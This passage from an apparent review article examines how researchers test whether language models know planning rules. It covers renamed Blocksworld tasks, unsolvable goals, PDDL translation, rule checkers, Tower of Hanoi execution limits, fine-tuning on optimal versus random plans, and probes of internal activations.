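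Good scores on these questions are ambiguous too, because the questions use the ordinary names and describe the domains only in prose. In the Logistics example that Kokel and colleagues print, the prompt describes where trucks and aeroplanes can go but omits the rule that a truck must be in the same place as a package to load it, which a model can infer from common sense. Adding the formal rules raised the score of DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, from 21% to 32% on listing allowed actions and from 76% to 88% on questions about effects. The questions would test rule knowledge much better with the names replaced and the PDDL files included.

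### Answering the questions without being able to plan

Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions about eight of the domains, including Blocksworld. Its score on new questions about those domains rose from 51% to 96% for yes/no questions and from 20% to 93% for multiple-choice questions. They then gave it PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks, and it solved 44, compared with 24 before the training.

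Occasional mistakes can't easily explain such a low number, because a model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete about two thirds of eight-step plans. Granite had apparently learned to judge actions and plans that someone else proposed, which is not enough to produce a plan. It may also have learned regularities in how the questions were written. In the five domains left out of its training, it answered 81% of the yes/no questions and 71% of the multiple-choice ones correctly, so some of what it learned carried over.

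### Goals that no plan can reach

Impossible goals test knowledge of the domain as a whole. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 of PlanBench's small Blocksworld tasks and made each goal unreachable by adding one "x on y" condition. In the three-block task, for example, adding "C on A" to "A on B" and "B on C" would produce the impossible ring. The contradiction is in the goal, so it can be found without search.

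| o1-preview's response | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task: says that it is impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable task: gives an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable task: gives a full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable task: wrongly says that it is impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

With ordinary names, o1-preview failed to identify most of the unsolvable tasks, but it called none of the 600 solvable tasks impossible. Its correct answers therefore show some knowledge of what the rules allow. With random strings as names, it called 16% of the unsolvable tasks impossible. Without the results for solvable tasks, this could be mistaken for the same kind of knowledge, but it also called 11.5% of those impossible. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the 16% is hardly evidence that the model could tell the two kinds of task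 apart.

The models may fail because they don't detect the contradiction, or because a planning prompt normally calls for a plan. On ACPBench's yes/no questions about reachability, o1-preview was right 87% of the time, although many of those questions concern a single fact and are easier. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that, for reasoning problems more generally, models don't learn to detect unsolvable problems unless their training includes some. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by asking only whether a plan exists for the same Blocksworld goals.

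Newer models can answer hard questions about what is possible under rules they have never seen. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses randomly generated Petri nets, in which "places" hold tokens and "transitions" remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens, much as an action needs its preconditions. The places and transitions have arbitrary labels, so models can't rely on familiar words. Some questions ask whether a transition can ever fire, or whether the net can reach a state in which no transition can fire. Others ask how many states are reachable within a given number of steps, or the fewest steps needed to collect a given number of tokens.

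GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4%, 90.9% and 77.8% on the easy, medium and hard questions at its highest reasoning setting. At its medium setting, it scored 82.7%, 52.5% and 31.3%, where guessing would score about 25%. The prompt gave the same rules at both settings, and the model applied them well on easy nets, so it probably failed on hard nets at the medium setting because it explored too few of the possible states. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved only slightly fewer planning tasks after they were renamed, fell from 92.3% on easy questions to 46.9% on hard ones. A correct answer to a hard question is good evidence that a model knows the rules and can search the possible states, but a wrong answer doesn't show which ability was missing.

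### Illegal steps and missed goals

Plans themselves can also reveal more about rule knowledge if the scoring separates kinds of failure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked whether every action in a plan was allowed, whether the plan reached the goal, and whether the model recognised unsolvable tasks. They wrote 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in five domains and described the rules in English.

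The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They left out reasoning models because they were testing prompting methods designed for models without built-in reasoning. The scores therefore don't show what current models can do, but the types of error are informative.

GPT-4o with instructions to think step by step did best, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks. Across all models, between 46% and 64% of the plans contained an illegal action, depending on the prompting method. Only between 2.5% and 9% were legal throughout but missed the goal. The small fine-tuned model in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* showed the opposite pattern, rarely breaking a precondition but getting no closer to the goal.

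An illegal action may come from a wrong belief about the state rather than ignorance of the rules, as with GPT-4's attempt to attack object d. Each failed plan also went into only one category, so a plan with an illegal step counted as illegal even if it would have missed the goal anyway.

In a second test, the models acted as agents, taking one action at a time. They could look up the rules and the current state at any time, but an illegal action ended the attempt. The best score was only 40%, though this version need not be harder, since an agent could always read the task, make a complete plan and carry it out. The agents checked the current state before 7.3% of their actions, and 84% of the failed attempts on solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think checking the state would have exposed most of these errors. If so, many failures came from wrong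 beliefs about the state that the agents could have corrected.

The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks. When they did not act step by step, the models made 22 correct declarations, 13 of which were for one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Their declarations were rare but reliable, unlike those of o1-preview with random strings.

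## Giving the model an outside planner, a rule checker or the solution method

An agent that ends its attempt with an illegal action may have misread a rule, lost track of the state or not known what to do next. Researchers can narrow down the cause by having a program do one part of the work. If the failures then disappear, that part was probably the cause. If they persist, something else is at least partly responsible, unless the program's help has created a new difficulty.

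### Writing the rules for a classical planner

With an outside planner, the model only has to turn an English description of the task into PDDL files. VAL then checks the planner's plan against the correct files, which the model hasn't seen.

Take "overcome", the Mystery Blocksworld action for stacking. The English description says that the object must have pain and the other object must have province, and then lists what becomes true and false. The model has to turn this into PDDL:

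```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
```

Suppose the model swaps the two objects in the precondition, so that ?y needs pain and ?x needs province. If a and b both start on the table and the goal is that a craves b, the planner will return two steps: attack b, then overcome a from b. In Blocksworld terms, the hand picks up b and then stacks a, which it isn't holding. The plan is valid under the model's rules, but VAL rejects it.

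This example is realistic. Huang and Zhang (2024) found in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that open-weight models often swapped the blocks in the preconditions of "stack". They gave each model 100 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 100 Mystery Blocksworld tasks, and also had it plan directly from the same descriptions. The table shows how many correct plans out of 100 each approach produced.

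| Model | Blocksworld, model writes PDDL | Blocksworld, model plans | Mystery, model writes PDDL | Mystery, model plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 5 | 99 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 7 | 98 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 29 | 70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 86 | 54 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 96 | 95 | 74 |

GPT-4o solved none of the Mystery tasks by itself, but the planner solved 70 of them using files GPT-4o wrote. For those 70 tasks, GPT-4o could evidently write down the rules but couldn't find a plan. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 21 more tasks with the planner in Mystery Blocksworld, but no more in ordinary Blocksworld, where it already planned almost perfectly.

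Huang and Zhang took the Mystery tasks from PlanBench but generated the ones with ordinary names themselves, so comparing results between the two sets of names is less reliable than comparing the two approaches.

Models can also fail to plan when given the complete PDDL files. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models the files for 93 tasks from five domains. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all but two of the tasks from the same files, so the files contained the information needed. Newer models have largely closed this gap, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the eight domains show.

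### Stating the rules or copying them

A correct plan is good evidence that the model's files are accurate, because the planner gets the rules only from those files. The files could still contain errors in rules that the plan doesn't use.

These scores are much weaker evidence that the model understands the rules, because the prompt already states the rules. Huang and Zhang call the descriptions in the prompt "almost a word-by-word translation of PDDL". Even a small model can achieve a lot by copying such descriptions. The planner solved 99 of the Mystery tasks with files from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which solved nine by itself.

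In ordinary Blocksworld, Gemma's files led to only ten correct plans. Perhaps the familiar words led it to write the usual rules instead of those in the prompt, or perhaps slight differences in how the two descriptions refer to objects caused errors. All 100 prompts for a domain described the actions the same way, so one misreading could make it fail nearly every task.

Less formal descriptions are harder to copy. Huang and Zhang also described ordinary Blocksworld as a person might, without stating facts such as which blocks are clear. The number of correct plans fell from 89 to 60 with GPT-4o's files, from 94 to 68 with o3-mini's, and from 80 to 0 with Gemma 2 27B's. A model has to infer what the description leaves out or remember the Blocksworld rules from elsewhere.

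Mystery Blocksworld had no such informal version. A better test of understanding would describe an unfamiliar domain in ordinary prose, or show examples of its actions, so that the model could not copy the rules or recall them.

Formatting errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition", and the planner couldn't use any of its files. When Huang and Zhang supplied partly completed files, the model's score on ordinary Blocksworld rose from 0 to 45.

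Larger domains leave more room for mistakes, and a single wrong effect in a domain file can invalidate every plan that uses the affected action. In Barman, a cocktail-making domain with twelve actions, no model's files led to more than two correct plans out of 100, although DeepSeek-R1 solved 22 tasks by planning directly.

### Letting a program exclude illegal moves

A rule checker leaves the planning to the model but prevents it from breaking the rules. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tried this with the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The hardest starting positions need 31 moves.

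The models first tried to solve 50 puzzles unaided. One prompt gave only the rules, another added three worked examples, and a third used the examples to demonstrate a search guided by how far the tiles were from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with the search examples and 22% with the ordinary examples. GPT-5-mini solved at most 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making illegal moves. GPT-5-mini often gave up or asked for clarification when the prompt included examples.

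A program then applied the rules for the models. At each turn, it showed the model the board, the legal moves and the previous move, then carried out the move the model chose. Each attempt was limited to 50 turns. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it ran out of turns. On average, it made about 47 moves but got only about six moves closer to the goal.

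Schepanowski and Ling take this as a sign of weak planning. But GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles without the program, so the new format must have made some part of the task harder. One likely reason is that each move was a separate request, so the model couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next.

The experiment also counted any return to an earlier board as a failure, although undoing a bad move doesn't make the puzzle unsolvable. The models could have avoided reversing their last move, since the prompt showed it. But any other loop in the 8-puzzle takes at least twelve moves, and the prompt had no record of the earlier boards. The zero scores therefore show how badly the models chose moves when they had to start afresh each time. They may be able to plan much better in one go.

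A fairer version would show the model its full history, as *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) does in a similar set-up for the Tower of Hanoi.

### Returning a checker's criticism to the model

A checker can also test a whole plan after the model proposes it and report its errors. In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model suggests a plan, outside verifiers test it, and the model revises it until it passes. If the verifiers are sound, every plan that passes is valid.

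When a model solves a task with feedback from a rule checker, it hasn't solved it entirely on its own. An error message such as "b does not have province" gives the model both a rule and a fact about the state, and it may have got either one wrong. With enough attempts, the model may also solve an easy task by luck.

When a model failed, Schepanowski and Ling gave it up to three more tries, starting from the last board before the failure. In one version, the model received no explanation, which controlled for the effect of the extra attempts. In the others, the prompt named the error, either alone or with the length of the shortest solution.

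With the search examples and the fullest feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens. Gemini's rate rose from 2% to 18% with no explanation, and no kind of feedback raised it further. More detailed feedback lowered GPT-5-Thinking's score when it had the ordinary worked examples. Some of the benefit of a checker's criticism may therefore come from trying again without losing earlier progress.

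### Supplying the method for the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is the puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. The standard recursive method is to move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the others on top of it, treating each smaller stack the same way. With *n* discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

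In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether giving reasoning models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi would help. The models attempted each size of puzzle 25 times. Without the method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which take 255. When the prompt included the method as pseudocode, the models failed at about the same size as before.

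Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution. The result is good evidence that the main problem wasn't the lack of a method. The models probably already knew the method, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

To check whether this was specific to a famous puzzle, the team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue counters in a row have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. However, the pseudocode only describes trying each possible move and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still has to do the whole search. This result therefore can't distinguish failures of execution from failures of planning.

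In Tower of Hanoi, the model made more errors per move on larger puzzles. If "nearly perfect" with five discs means 24 successes out of 25, the model made a mistake on about 0.13% of moves. At that rate, it should still solve eight discs 71% of the time. But its first error with eight discs typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. Randomness in choosing the next token doesn't explain the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always chose the most likely token.

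### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

Critics soon questioned whether the Apple experiments measured reasoning at all. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that at ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available to most of the models. But the models failed with well under 13 discs. Lawsen therefore suggests that they cut their answers short on purpose, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Cutting answers short can't explain illegal moves near the beginning of a 255-move solution.

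A related observation may explain them better. Lawsen notes that for large puzzles, the models went straight to the list of moves without writing out each position in their reasoning. A move is more likely to be wrong if the model hasn't written down where the discs are. Shojaee and colleagues also found that reasoning traces became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even though plenty of tokens remained.

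Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They did so with high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that they could state the method, perhaps from memory, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out.

The most serious flaw was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in eleven crossings.

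Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did much better on the solvable versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with shorter puzzles, those with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over. The smaller boat leaves few safe routes, so the solver has to search for one.

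The same team tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still failed at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer wasn't the whole problem. Occasional slips could also have contributed, because the eight-disc solution still has 255 moves. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they struggled with as few as four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing. Models had also looped in the 8-puzzle when the solution was spread over many requests.

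Other critics argue that the models should have been allowed to run code. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, report that without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a code interpreter, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning GPT-4o solved it, typically by writing a program that searched all the possibilities.

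Twenty pairs were too many for such a search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty strategy and gave a wrong answer, while o4-mini tested its first strategy, found a fault and switched to one that worked. Each result comes from a single conversation, so they illustrate what can happen more than how often it happens.

Shojaee and colleagues respond that a tool would hide the reasoning they wanted to measure, just as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. When the program does the search, the model's job is to state the rules correctly, much as it is when a model writes PDDL. For o4-mini, the code also served as a checker, since running it showed that the first strategy didn't work.

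### Measuring execution by itself

The Tower of Hanoi requires both a method and many accurate moves, so *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires almost nothing but execution, with no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns a number to each of a set of words and then lists words from the set one after another, and the model has to keep a running total of their numbers.

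All but the smallest models that answered without reasoning were almost always right on the first step. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, got fewer than half of its attempts right by the fifteenth turn. Mistakes also led to more mistakes, as the models became less accurate on later turns when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation. Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. In a single answer, DeepSeek-R1 could carry out over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432, and GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100.

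Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple results also reflect execution failures, since the models began correctly and went wrong later. Their experiment shows that models can fail a long task even with a perfect plan. It doesn't show how far a model would get with the Tower of Hanoi, where it must track every disc instead of a single total.

Very long solutions are possible if a system corrects errors at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks for each move separately and repeats the request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of the others. It also discards answers whose form suggests confusion. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

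1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Relatively small models without built-in reasoning were good enough.

The 8-puzzle experiment also asked for one move at a time, and every attempt failed. Splitting up the task probably helps in the Tower of Hanoi because a known method determines the next move, so the model only has to execute it and each request can stand alone. In the 8-puzzle, choosing a good move requires looking ahead, and splitting up the task can make this planning harder because the model loses its earlier work with each new request.

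Newer models also need less help with long plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans are close to the shortest possible. The model's traces list which blocks have to move before each goal block, and they grow in proportion to the plan's complexity. In the models the Apple team tested, traces became shorter when the puzzles got too hard. The failure at eight discs was therefore found in models from early 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

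### What else the help changes

The evidence is stronger when help removes a failure than when it doesn't. Information about the domain already in the planner can't explain GPT-4o's 70 Mystery Blocksworld plans. But the help itself may have introduced new failures when Barman scores stayed near zero with a planner, or when 8-puzzle scores fell to zero with a list of legal moves. Each design therefore needs a control for anything else the help changes.

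| Help from outside | What the model still has to do | What else changes | A useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | State the rules and the task | The model must write exact PDDL and may simply copy the rules | Correct the syntax automatically; describe an unfamiliar domain informally |
| List of legal moves | Choose moves that lead to the goal | The model may lose its plan between moves | Show the full history; allow several moves per request |
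| Criticism of a failed plan | Repair the plan | The model gets extra attempts and learns about the rules | Allow the same number of attempts without criticism |
| Solution method | Carry out the steps | The prompt is longer, and the model may already know the method | Add irrelevant text of the same length; use an unfamiliar puzzle |
| Code interpreter | Express the rules or a method as a program | The model may remember a published program | Change a rule so that the published program fails |

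Of the experiments with outside help, only Huang and Zhang's used renamed tasks. The 8-puzzle and Tower of Hanoi results show that models can fail at planning or execution when the names are familiar. Repeating those experiments with random strings as names would show whether renaming mainly makes it harder to find a solution or to carry one out.

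## Models trained on plans that succeed without full command of the rules

Outside help can show why a model fails. When a model succeeds, its valid plans may still depend on only some of the rules. Few people outside the big AI companies know which plans those companies' models were trained on, so some researchers have trained smaller models on plans they generated themselves. They then tested what the models had learned about actions those plans left out.

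### Training on good plans and on random ones

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, gave Gemma 2 9B extra training, called fine-tuning, on planning tasks. Each example contained a goal, an initial state and a plan. The examples didn't state the rules, so the model had to pick them up from the plans. The researchers trained separate versions on three kinds of plan:

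- **Optimal plans** came from a classical planner and led directly to the goal.
- **Random walks** consisted of two to five legal actions chosen at random. The state at the end became the goal.
- **Cycle-free random walks** were similar but never returned to an earlier state.

Within each domain, all versions trained on the same number of plans, about 22,000 in Blocksworld and 16,000 in a simplified Logistics. The Blocksworld tasks had three to five blocks, and the Logistics tasks had one aeroplane and three or four packages.

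The researchers then gave each version 166 new tasks similar in size to the training tasks. They also stopped its plans at a random step, listed every possible next action, legal or not, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. The model passed this test only if it ranked every legal action above every illegal one. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Training plans | Blocksworld goals reached | Blocksworld rankings passed | Logistics goals reached | Logistics rankings passed |
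|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 9% | 99% | 4% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 99% | 36% | 100% | 33% |
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 100% | 82% |

All the versions planned almost perfectly, but those trained on optimal plans rarely distinguished legal actions from illegal ones, which a planning score alone would not have shown.

### What optimal plans leave out

The way language models train largely explains the result. Suppose that after a given text, action *a* comes next in a share *q*(*a*) of the training examples, and the model gives it probability *p*(*a*). Training reduces the average penalty

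−Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

which is lowest when *p*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) for every action.

In the three-block task with C on A, there are 18 possible actions, not counting those that put a block on itself. Only two are legal: unstacking C from A and picking up B. The optimal plan starts by unstacking C, so training pushes the probability of that action towards 1 and all the others towards 0. It penalises picking up B, which is legal, in the same way as picking up A, which is not. If the model ranked the other 17 actions at random, picking up B would come first among them about 6% of the time. Scores of 9% and 4% therefore suggest that the model's probabilities contain little information about which other moves are legal.

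Random walks include all kinds of legal actions and no illegal ones, so a model that imitates them well will rank most actions correctly. Cycle-free walks omit any action that leads back to an earlier state, so they never undo the last action, even though doing so is always legal in Blocksworld. A model that imitated these walks perfectly would tend to fail the ranking test at every step except the first. If the tested plans have two, three, four or five steps equally often, a random step is the first one 32% of the time, which is close to the actual scores of 36% and 33%.

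The ranking test therefore partly measures how closely the training plans match the test. Its results are good evidence that a model can plan well without giving legal moves higher probabilities than illegal ones, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't know which moves are legal, since the model is never asked to identify them. The test is also strict, because a single misplaced action counts as failure.

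### Legal plans that never reach the goal

Larger tasks produced the opposite pattern. Emami and colleagues gave the Blocksworld versions 261 tasks from PlanBench with six to ten blocks.

| Training plans | Six blocks: no illegal action | Six blocks: goal reached | Ten blocks: no illegal action | Ten blocks: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 64% | 59% | 10% | 6% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 53% | 53% | 4% | 0% |
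| Random walks | 72% | 0% | 58% | 0% |

With six blocks, 72% of the plans from the version trained on random walks contained no illegal actions, but none reached the goal. Its training gave it little practice with distant goals, because the walks were short and often undid their own steps. Reversing a tower of six blocks, by comparison, takes 12 actions.

A short plan has fewer chances to go wrong, so the 72% doesn't show that this version knew the rules best. If its plans had four actions, it needed to get only 92% of steps right for 72% of the plans to be legal. A version that kept 64% of its 12-action plans legal would have got 96% of steps right. The random-walk version's probabilities stopped separating legal from illegal actions on these larger tasks, so its good ranking didn't extend far beyond its training. The results for optimal plans varied widely between training runs, with a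 standard deviation of 27 percentage points for goals reached at six blocks, so small differences between versions mean little.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, found an even sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on eight domains, with 4,000 tasks each and the rules described in English, then tested it on two new domains, the Tower of Hanoi and Storage. About 20% of its plans were legal throughout, but none reached the goal. They trained another version on descriptions with shuffled sentences and on plans that stated each action's preconditions and effects. All of its plans in the new domains were legal, but again none reached the goal.

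The second version had apparently learned to follow unfamiliar rules without learning to plan with them. But a model can score perfectly for legality without knowing all the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, it can keep moving the smallest disc back and forth.

### A planner that kept the old names

Huang and colleagues also tested their first version on Mystery Blocksworld. It solved 98.5% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks of familiar length, but none of its Mystery plans was valid or even legal. It used the original action names, as in "put down object 1", instead of "attack" and "succumb", even when the researchers supplied the first action in the new vocabulary.

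The model may have noticed the resemblance to Blocksworld, even though its score of zero looks like complete dependence on familiar words. Its answers often formed a legal sequence of Blocksworld actions, but the objects didn't match those in the task. The model could have scored zero because it didn't understand the renamed rules or because it couldn't stop writing the vocabulary it was trained on.

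The renamed prompt also wrongly defines an object as having province if it doesn't crave another object. In Blocksworld terms, a block would be clear if it isn't on top of another block, when the real condition is that no block is on top of it. The prompt then contradicts itself by listing an object that has province and craves another. This might confuse a careful reader, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "put down".

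Training with many vocabularies can remove the problem. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, one version of the fine-tuned model was trained on tasks that increasingly used placeholders such as "a_0" and "p_3", reassigned for each task. It solved all 100 Blocksworld tasks when tested with placeholders, while a version trained and tested with ordinary names solved 90.

The placeholders didn't help everywhere. With them, the average score over ten domains fell from 82.9% to 71.4%, and the score in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%. The version trained with placeholders also solved no problems in the two domains it hadn't trained on. A model can therefore succeed after renaming because it has practiced with changing names in a known domain, even if it can't plan in a new one.

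Formatting can matter as much as names. When the researchers removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the training plans, the Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%, even though a program restored the missing symbols before VAL checked the answers.

### What a probe can show

A model's output may not show everything it has learned, so researchers also look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from these numbers. Emami and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a proposed action was legal.

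The probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in every version of Gemma, including those trained on optimal plans. Because most actions are illegal, a probe that always answered "illegal" would often be right more than 90% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of legal actions found with the share of "legal" answers that are correct. The probes scored about 1 from the model's middle layers onwards, whereas always answering "illegal" would score 0.

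So the models trained on optimal plans contained information about legality that their probabilities didn't reflect. One reason may be that the probe uses activations from every word of the proposed action, including the closing bracket, whereas the probability of each word depends only on the text before it. A model might be able to judge an action after reading it without being able to propose it.

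Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in versions of Qwen2 that had learned to mark wrong steps. The best version identified 99.2% of planted mistakes, and 90.5% of the steps it marked were wrong. Yet this training didn't help the model produce more valid plans. In one example in the paper, another version repeatedly proposes unstacking the blue block, marks the step as wrong, and then proposes nearly the same step.

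A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it to plan. Emami and colleagues didn't test for a causal link. A probe can also learn part of the task by combining simpler information in the activations. Running the same kind of probe on the model before fine-tuning would be a useful control. If it did equally well there, the training plans would not be the source of the information.

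A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In the random-walk versions, probes perfectly detected whether the hand was empty but did poorly on whether one block was on another. Yet the legality probes did well, even though the legality of unstacking depends on whether one block is on another. The model may have stored this fact in a form that a simple classifier can't detect, or in its activations for another part of the text. The probe may also have had too few positive examples, since most pairs of blocks are not stacked.

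### The whole state or only what the goal needs

A planner doesn't always need to track the complete state. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) separates what a model needs to predict the effects of any action from what it needs to choose the next one. In the paper's task, an agent moves along a row of containers and rearranges the objects in them. Predicting the result of any action requires knowing where every object is, but choosing the next action may only require knowing which object to move next and which direction it is in.

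After fine-tuning, Mistral reached the goal in 92% of these tasks, and 97% of its answers followed the rules. In similar models, probes identified the next object and its direction well but mostly failed to identify which container held each object. The models seemed to keep the information needed for the goal and drop much of the rest.

However, the researchers could read the missing locations almost perfectly from one model's activations for the prompt words that named the objects. The model may therefore look up a location when needed instead of carrying all the locations forward at each step. Training on less direct plans also didn't necessarily make the activations record more of the world's rules, so the advantage of random walks in Gemma's rankings may not extend to what models represent internally.

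The same distinction complicates a well-known experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on the board game Othello and read the board from its activations. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that most of an Othello board can be worked out from the list of legal moves. A probe for the whole board could therefore succeed on a model that tracked only what it needed to predict legal moves.

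### Good routes from an incoherent map

Models can also navigate successfully without full knowledge of the domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions. On new trips, the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Almost all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe correctly identified its current intersection in 91% of cases.

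Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, without looking at the board, still makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Its errors would appear only in a long sequence of moves, because a move is illegal only when the column is full.

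Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

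The shortest-path model also performed badly after detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. As with Gemma, training on good routes helped the model succeed on familiar trips but prepared it poorly for legal moves that a good route would avoid.

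The strange map was misleading about the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the model's activations accurately represent nearly every intersection. They also showed that the model uses this representation. When they changed the activations that represent its position, its move was right for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

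According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes errors because it loses track of its position on long, unusual routes. Strengthening the signal for its true position raised its score for consistent continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. Being wrong about the state in this way is different from not knowing the rules, a distinction that GPT-4's attempt to attack object d also illustrated.

The shortest-path model did have a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, though they found a usable representation of the direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues' figure of 91% came from a different kind of probe and counted positions along routes, so frequently visited intersections could raise it. How well a model seems to represent its world can depend heavily on which probe researchers use and what they count.

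### From small trained planners to reasoning models

Gemma and the shortest-path taxi model show that a model can succeed at familiar tasks without full command of the rules. They don't show how often this happens in reasoning models, which differ from both in several important ways.

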